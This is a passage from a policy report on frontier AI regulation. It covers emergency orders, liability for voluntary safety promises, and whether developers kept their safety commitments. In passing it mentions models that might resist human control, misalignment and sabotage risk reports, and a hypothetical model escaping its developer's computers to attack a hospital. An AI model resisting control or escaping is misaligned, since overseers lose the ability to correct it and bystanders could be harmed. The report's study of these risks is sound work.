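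The Secretary begins with a provisional order. If a developer receives one on 1 March, it has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days of that request, by 10 April at the latest. The order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only after finding again that the danger is imminent.

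Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might be able to afford the fine. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

The bill also limits the government. Courts could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. While an order was provisional, they could hear only constitutional claims. No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some protection against sudden restrictions like the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but only if the government cited such a risk as its reason.

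Many cases fall between "inadequate" and "imminent". If a verifier judged a model's safeguards inadequate but saw no sign of imminent disaster, the bill would give the Secretary no power to stop the model.

#### Effect on state laws

The bill would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, though lawyers might argue over whether existing obligations count as "new". In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

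Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's whistleblower rules would probably survive. A state law that required developers to take reasonable care might apparently survive too, as long as it did not regulate disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill would therefore displace these three states' moderate laws while leaving some room for a stricter kind that no state has passed. It had not become law by early December 2026.

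### Deciding what is adequate

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, which makes it hard to say when safeguards are good enough. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Reuters could not establish what the senators meant by "reasonable".

The FRONTIER Act does offer a definition. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage:

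1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The benefits are larger, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the verdict would depend on a guess. A developer could also justify more danger by predicting more benefits, even though its customers would enjoy many of those benefits and strangers would bear much of the danger.

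A hazard scale would avoid some of this guesswork. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that American agencies and national laboratories define levels of hazard and the safeguards that each one requires, as the Energy Department's categories do for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels do for laboratories. Officials could test which level a model had reached more easily than they could estimate the probability of a disaster. OpenAI's framework already has similar tiers, so the idea is workable. Officials would still have to decide how much protection each level needs, with far less experience than nuclear inspectors have, but they would make that decision publicly and only once for all companies.

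Courts also apply the word "reasonable" to surgeons and engineers without a formula. They look at what careful people in the same profession do, and sometimes conclude that the whole profession is careless. Over time their decisions make the word's meaning clearer. But this process needs a series of cases, and the duty is meant to prevent the first catastrophe. The human rights committee prefers to put broad principles in the statute and details in codes that officials can revise quickly, which seems better. This would combine a duty to prevent harm with Europe's way of filling in the details.

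When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The senators' version would have required the developer to show that it had taken reasonable steps. In a hearing on an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Because current tests are weak, the first rule could delay a safe model, and the second could fail to stop a dangerous one.

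### What regulators know

A regulator could have every legal power it needs and still lack the staff to use them. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that British regulators warned the human rights committee about this in February, saying legal powers alone would not be enough. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. Developers have more engineers and computing power than regulators do, and years of familiarity with their own models.

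A regulator can assess a model without knowing more about it than the developer does. If the law makes the developer show that a model is safe to release, officials mainly have to find the weak points in its argument. The AI Security Institute has persuaded companies to change their models despite knowing far less about them than the companies did, which suggests that a capable public team can find faults the developer missed.

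There are also ways to reduce the gap in knowledge. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed specialists, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place independent examiners inside the companies, like those who oversee major banks. This precedent is imperfect, because American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and still failed to prevent it. Examiners who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions.

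Compulsory testing has some support in the industry. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release. The company wants governments to build on standards that industry and others are already developing, but to keep authority over the requirements. That would save time, but a regulator that took most of its standards from developers would find it harder to tell them that their usual practice was inadequate.

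### Models from abroad

A British regulator would have little control over how companies build most frontier models, and it could not halt a training run in California. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

A British regulator could refuse to let a company sell a model in Britain until the company supplied evidence of safety. The EU's law relies on control of market access in a similar way, but the British market is smaller, so a developer might release its models there late or not at all. British users would then lose the benefits of a model but could still be exposed to its dangers, such as cyberattacks from abroad.

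Chinese open-weight models are a harder problem because people can download them from anywhere. A British ban might deter a hospital or bank from using one, but would hardly deter a criminal. This is a strong argument for the committee's fifth approach, an international convention, and the committee is gathering evidence on how Britain could secure one during its 2027 G20 presidency. The United States is in a much stronger position because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to its laws.

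### Lost speed

In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer said governments are reluctant to regulate because the United States fears falling behind China and Britain fears harming economic growth. The peer responded that regulation and growth are compatible (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add as much as £38 billion to Britain's output each year. On that figure, a three-month halt to all further AI adoption would leave annual output about £9.5 billion lower than otherwise. Holding back one new model would cost much less, because businesses could keep adopting existing ones.

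The committee argues that regulation would speed up adoption, because people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which are held accountable for their mistakes, but less convincing for everyday chatbots, which became popular without such a law.

The proposals also differ greatly in how much they would delay releases. Prior approval delays every model it covers, including safe ones, and a slow regulator could make that delay long. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act delays only the models that officials decide to stop. A developer racing a Chinese rival would therefore lose little time to the emergency power unless its own model appeared to pose an imminent danger.

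## How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

While legislators debate these proposals, several older laws, none of which mentions AI, can already give a company's voluntary promise some legal force.

The developer in the SB 53 example skipped an outside test to beat a rival. Suppose it had promised that "Independent experts test every model before we release it" only on its website, and not in its SB 53 framework. California could not fine it for breaking that promise. Customers, investors, victims and business partners might still have claims, but each group would have to prove something different.

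### Misleading customers

To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. "Material" means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

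*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC can use this power to enforce AI companies' public pledges. The agency judges a statement by the "net impression" it gives an ordinary consumer, so some hedging in the wording may not protect the company. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis, but most ended in settlements, so judges have seldom ruled on the FTC's reading.

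The word "every" in the example helps the FTC because one untested release makes the sentence false. The company then misleads new customers for as long as the sentence stays on its website. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital choosing a model might care about outside tests, but someone who wants recipes probably never read the page.

A first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine. The order can make the promise a legal duty, often for 20 years, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

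The current FTC may not want to bring such a case. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the administration, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would use deception law against AI companies that steer their models' answers in ways consumers would not expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the proposal creates uncertainty for companies with their own responsible-AI commitments. For example, a developer that had promised to reduce bias in hiring advice might face FTC action for keeping its promise if it did not tell users how it had changed the answers. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy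 in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that a company's claims about accuracy and fairness cannot support a deception case. A promise of outside testing is easier to enforce than a promise of fairness, because whether the test took place is a factual question.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and so can some customers. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue if they lost money or property because of an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. A subscriber who paid $20 for a month's access because of the promise could recover at most $20, so a lawyer would take the case only on behalf of thousands of subscribers. A judge could also order the company to stop making the false claim.

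Four nonprofits are seeking much more under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of breaking it. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the groups call unlawful include developing superintelligence, and that no court had ruled by 13 November.

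The nonprofits use the executives' warnings of catastrophe as evidence, so their case relies more on companies' admissions than on their promises. The nonprofits must also show that they suffered a loss themselves. California courts sometimes count the staff time an organisation diverts to fighting a practice as a loss, but freezing a whole industry would be an extraordinary remedy for such a loss.

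### Misleading investors

Companies that sell shares to the public face stricter rules about what they say. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contained a materially false statement or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. If the false statement was only on a website or in an interview, shareholders have to sue under the general rule against securities fraud. They must then prove that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly, that investors relied on it, and that it caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue.

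Suppose the developer repeats its testing promise in its share-offering document after it has already skipped a test. Investors pay $100 a share, and the price falls to $80 when a newspaper reveals the truth. They can claim up to $20 a share. If the company shows that $15 of the fall came from a general drop in AI stocks, $5 is left:

$5 × 10 million shares = $50 million

That is 50 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But investors would get nothing if the share price did not move, and the company would argue that one missed test was too minor to matter to them.

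There is some evidence that investors care about safety. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its share offering until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Lawyers are already bringing shareholder suits over AI. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) cites a Stanford count of 53 AI-related shareholder class actions by mid-2025 and a median settlement of $11.5 million. The government securities cases it describes concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Such exaggeration is easier to connect to a share price than a skipped safety test is.

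Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its offering, refers to the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence" safety and explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. However, Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, so members of the public cannot enforce this duty.

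Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. For example, the developer's shareholders would be better off if the early release raised profits and nobody found out about the missing test. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to the public.

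### Negligence

A person harmed by the untested model could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable developer would, that this failure caused the harm, and that they suffered a loss the law recognises.

Voluntary standards matter most in deciding what conduct is reasonable. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* quotes American courts that found industry standards "often highly probative" on this point, and others that admitted advisory guidelines as evidence without treating them as conclusive. As with the audits in the White House accord, a practice that most developers follow can count even against a developer that never promised to follow it.

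The company's own promise is weaker evidence of the legal standard of care than the industry's practice. Courts generally do not treat a company's internal rules as that standard, partly because doing so would punish companies for aiming higher than the law requires. In many American states, however, a company that undertakes to protect others and does it carelessly can be liable to people who relied on the undertaking, or whom the carelessness put at greater risk. A hospital that skipped its own checks because the developer had promised outside checks would have a fairly good case.

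Causation is the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. Suppose a criminal uses the model to shut down the hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that outside testers would probably have found the weakness, that the developer would have fixed it, and that the criminal could not easily have used another model. The developer would also blame the criminal. In addition, people can sue for negligence only after the damage is done, as happened with the lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

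Following industry standards can also reduce punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Fryc lists exceptions, such as when a company followed the standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it. A developer whose staff had objected to an untested release would find it hard to claim good faith.

### Contracts with customers and governments

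A public pledge is not usually a contract, because the public gives the company nothing in return. A customer can make the promise binding by writing it into the purchase agreement. If a bank's contract requires outside experts to test each model before the bank receives it, then to recover damages the bank has to prove only that the contract exists, that the developer broke it, and what the breach cost.

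The bank's loss may be close to zero if the untested model worked well, so a careful bank would agree on a remedy in advance, such as a refund or a right to cancel. It should also check the standard terms for a clause under which the written contract replaces all earlier statements. Such clauses are common and could exclude the promise on the website.

As large customers, governments could demand strong safety terms, but they may instead press a developer to drop its own limits. In February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August,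 a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

### Texas and Colorado

Some legislatures have offered companies a legal benefit for following voluntary standards, usually an *affirmative defence*, which lets a company escape liability by proving a particular fact, even if it broke the law. They most often name the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

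Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. A company has a defence if it complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one and discovered the violation itself, for instance through an internal review. The discovery requirement, which Fryc's description of the defence leaves out, gives developers a reason to look for their own mistakes.

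Colorado used to give companies more legal credit for following a voluntary framework, but it has given none since it repealed its 2024 act. That act required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show this with a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework. Fryc, who wrote before the repeal, adds that developers and users of AI also had an affirmative defence.

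Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect. The legislature removed the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation.

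| | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Colorado from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | AI that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause certain harms | High-risk AI in important decisions about people | Automated tools that materially influence such decisions |
| Is there a duty of reasonable care? | No | Yes | No |
| What does a company gain by following NIST's framework? | A defence, if it also found its own violation | A defence, and a way to show reasonable care | Nothing under the act |
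| Who enforces it? | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |

Neither state's law would help the developer in the example much. The Texas defence applies only to lawsuits under the Texas act, so it would not stop the hospital from suing for negligence. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability lawsuits. To qualify, according to Fryc, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices, and send the state's attorney general a data sheet with the foreseeable risks and the results of its red-teaming.

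### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious exchange. A developer that volunteered for private oversight would get a safe harbour from lawsuits over what users do with its models. The system would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
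2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. Developers choose a body, or stay out of the system.
3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. A certified developer is protected from negligence and similar lawsuits when somebody misuses its model.
5. A developer loses the protection if the body revokes its certificate. The protection also does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

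Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection because people can misuse intelligence in almost unlimited ways. Ball also worries that judges and juries without expertise would write the first AI safety standards. The existing system is also expensive, since only about half of the money from American injury lawsuits reaches the victims.

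The comparison with the phone company is not entirely convincing. A model may explain how to carry out an attack or do part of the work, whereas a phone company does not give a fraudster expert advice. Developers can also train a model, unlike a phone line, to refuse certain requests.

If the developer in the example had joined, its certifier could punish the missing test even if nobody had been hurt. But the hospital would have a harder case, because it would have to show that skipping the test was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, not just careless. The safe harbour would not apply if the model escaped from the developer's own computers and attacked the hospital by itself, because Ball limits the protection to misuse by others. Consumer protection and other statutes would still apply.

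Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But officials might hesitate to impose a penalty that could expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

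The scheme also works only if developers fear lawsuits enough to join. Ball suggests compromises, such as limiting full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, a court might presume that the developer took reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. This seems better than a complete safe harbour, because victims of the largest disasters would keep some chance of compensation. But it would also make joining less attractive to a company that worries mostly about large disasters.

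### Vague wording and the right to revise

The developer could have avoided most of its legal trouble by writing, "We aim to have outside experts test our major models, and we may revise this policy." It could then skip a test without making the sentence false, so customers would struggle to show that it had misled them. Courts often dismiss investors' claims over such general aspirations because no sensible investor would rely on them. In a contract, a promise that the company can drop whenever it likes gives the other party little to enforce. The change would make the least difference in a negligence case, because the jury could still consider what a reasonable developer would have done.

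A developer's right to revise its policy does not excuse having a false policy before the revision. If the developer promises a test, skips it on Monday and rewrites the policy on Friday, the policy was still false for four days. The right to revise also does not excuse a false statement about the past, such as "outside experts tested this model".

Companies use cautious wording. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that could cover both promises it has kept and promises it has not yet kept. Anthropic (2026) also called its main safety policy a "voluntary framework" when it rewrote the policy in February. By July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. A company that numbers the versions of its policy and publishes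 a list of changes is being honest that the policy is temporary, but this makes it harder for anyone to argue that they relied on a particular promise lasting.

Legal exposure probably makes companies promise less, though the evidence is thin. Before Anthropic filed its share-offering document, The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that candour about danger would now carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs' lawyers could quote it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the document made most of its plans to slow down depend on the rest of the industry. Investors cannot sue a company for failing to do something it never promised, though it can still do more than it tells them it will.

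Anthropic disclosed the danger, however. Nolan found a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that the company may become worse at measuring whether its models are aligned. Securities law encourages this combination of frank warnings and cautious promises, because a company can be liable for omitting a serious risk or exaggerating its safety.

AI safety policies may develop as privacy policies did. Companies kept publishing privacy policies despite hundreds of FTC cases, but the policies became notorious for being long and hard to understand. If the same happens to AI safety policies, customers who want a firm commitment to outside testing will have to get it written into their contracts.

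## Whether developers keep promises that no law enforces

Few safety promises are written into contracts or come before a court, so most depend on the company's willingness to keep them. Researchers have tested whether companies keep them, but mostly using documents that the companies wrote about themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies had kept the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts access to model weights to the staff who need it. Each of the 16 signatories earned a point for every question on which its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (about 76%),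 and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%). The average was 53%. The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%.

The signatories scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that generate either and received the points anyway. Such a company could receive four points this way, the same as Apple's total score. The eight companies that did make these models averaged 84%.

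The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another, so either eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%, or ten did and the average was 23%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34%.

Companies tended to do well on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which also served as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

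The study scores only public information, but the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A zero for weight security could mean that a company has poor security, or that it has excellent security and withholds the details to avoid helping thieves. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some exploitation.

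The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. But the six are among the largest developers and might have tested their models just as much if the White House had never asked. The overall average of 53% is therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how often they keep their promises.

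### The Seoul commitments

One part of the Seoul commitments of 2024 is easier to check. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Twenty companies had signed, so at least eight of them were missing from METR's count.

xAI published a draft in time for the deadline, but it applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the date had passed, and xAI published the final version in August.

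In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or named the capabilities that would make it pause development. The Seoul text had asked signatories to define when a risk becomes intolerable, so most of the frameworks lacked their most important part. The criteria were stricter than the pledge, however, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise.

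Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety information about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to report publicly on its models. Google had called the early release experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models, which makes the accusation hard to prove.

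### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise of any large developer and later withdrew most of it. In 2023, its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described a "commitment to pause the scaling" of its models as perhaps the most notable part of its new policy. Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind.

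Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the promise. It sorted safeguards into levels, the third of which, ASL-3, was for models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, among other dangers. The policy stated that if Anthropic could not yet protect such a model from theft and another model in training became equally capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

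Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced that rule. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay highly capable models if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, where a promise to pause would matter most.

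Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. Anthropic also said it often could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. In addition, no single company could implement some of the strictest safeguards. A report from the research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

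Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. A LessWrong commenter on the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic's employees had never presented the policy as depending on what other companies did.

The same essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends revisions in general. Its author, who had some influence over the original design, wants readers to judge each change on its merits and worries that a presumption against change makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. That argument is reasonable for technical details, such as which test to use, but less convincing for a promise meant to hold when keeping it became inconvenient.

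The old policy was more conditional than its critics suggest. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. But Anthropic removed the old rule because it expected a situation in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, and version 3.0 acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

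Two smaller changes attracted less attention. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. When it activated the third level in May 2025, as a precaution, it had not written the fourth. By then the company promised only to describe a level's safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the third level's security standard, which had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state, to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet when the requirement was about to take effect.

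### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded the risk remaining after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. Until April 2025, the company's rule was not to release a model above medium (Fortune, 2025). The current *Preparedness Framework* grades a model's capabilities instead. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized", and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

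Some of this is relabelling, since the old rule also let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to medium. But the new rule replaces that fixed limit with OpenAI's own judgment of what is sufficient. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

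OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as an improvement. It argues that safety will depend more on real-world safeguards as models become more capable, and that the new requirements for those safeguards are stronger. Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards. This was the first model it treated as High in biology, so OpenAI had replaced the rule shortly before the rule clearly mattered for one of its models.

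In the same revision of its voluntary framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because it said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service instead. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. Signatories to the European code have a legal duty to examine manipulation, so OpenAI (2026) covered it in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May.

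In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also disclosed that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, making Astra the first OpenAI model with that label. Applying the label counts in the company's favour, because it required stronger safeguards on a product OpenAI was keen to sell. But OpenAI was revising the framework just as the highest threshold applied for the first time.

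The original framework assigned the research, testing and forecasting to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described the team as disbanded in July 2026, while OpenAI insists that it still exists. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

### Google DeepMind's conditional framework

Google DeepMind has had less to retract because it promised less. In May 2024 it published its first Frontier Safety Framework, which it called exploratory and aimed to implement by early 2025. In the February 2025 version, it described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

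Google's reason, much like the one Anthropic gave a year later, was that safeguards at one company do little for society if other companies have none. Critics can reply that if every developer waits for the others, nobody has to start. In September 2025 Google extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. On manipulation, this was the opposite of OpenAI's change, though covering more risks does not make the promise about any of them firmer.

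### Promises that companies kept or exceeded

Companies have kept some specific promises, including inconvenient ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required one. Its new policy also calls for a broader Risk Report every three to six months, and it issued one that February and another in August.

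Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its own goals early. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method that was at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic declared success in October 2026, after running and judging its own comparison of an automated system with several months of results from the programme.

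Access for outsiders is stronger evidence, because outsiders can disagree with the company in public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that they have begun work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have this access, and the company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

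METR has used its access to criticise the companies that grant it. In October it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that covered the risk of the company's models pursuing harmful aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The arrangement has limits, however. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

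On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is close to what the company had promised in its general commitment to pause, which it gave up nine months earlier. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic therefore did more than its written policy required, but it can resume releases whenever it chooses.

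### Broken, rewritten or too vague to judge

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asserts that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its commitments. That phrase covers different kinds of conduct. A company *breaks* a promise if it does not do what it said when the date or condition arrives and the promise is still in force. It *rewrites* a promise if it changes the text before then. Some promises are *too vague* for any observable fact to show that the company failed to keep them.

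| Promise | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: a final safety framework within three months of its February 2025 draft | Published in August 2025 | Broken, then met late |
| Anthropic: test its models every three months | One round in 2024 finished three days late | Broken, trivially |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | General rule removed in February 2026 | Rewritten before it applied |
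| OpenAI: release no model above medium risk | New rule in April 2025 | Rewritten before it applied |
| White House signatories: "empower" their safety teams | Companies and critics can read the word differently | Too vague |
| Anthropic: a sabotage report for models well beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | Published for Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept |

The clear breaches are mostly small, and Anthropic's late tests are known only because the company listed its own shortfalls. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The most demanding promises, those to hold back a model, are in the "rewritten" rows. Counting only broken promises would therefore make developers look fairly reliable, but would leave out the cases that matter most.

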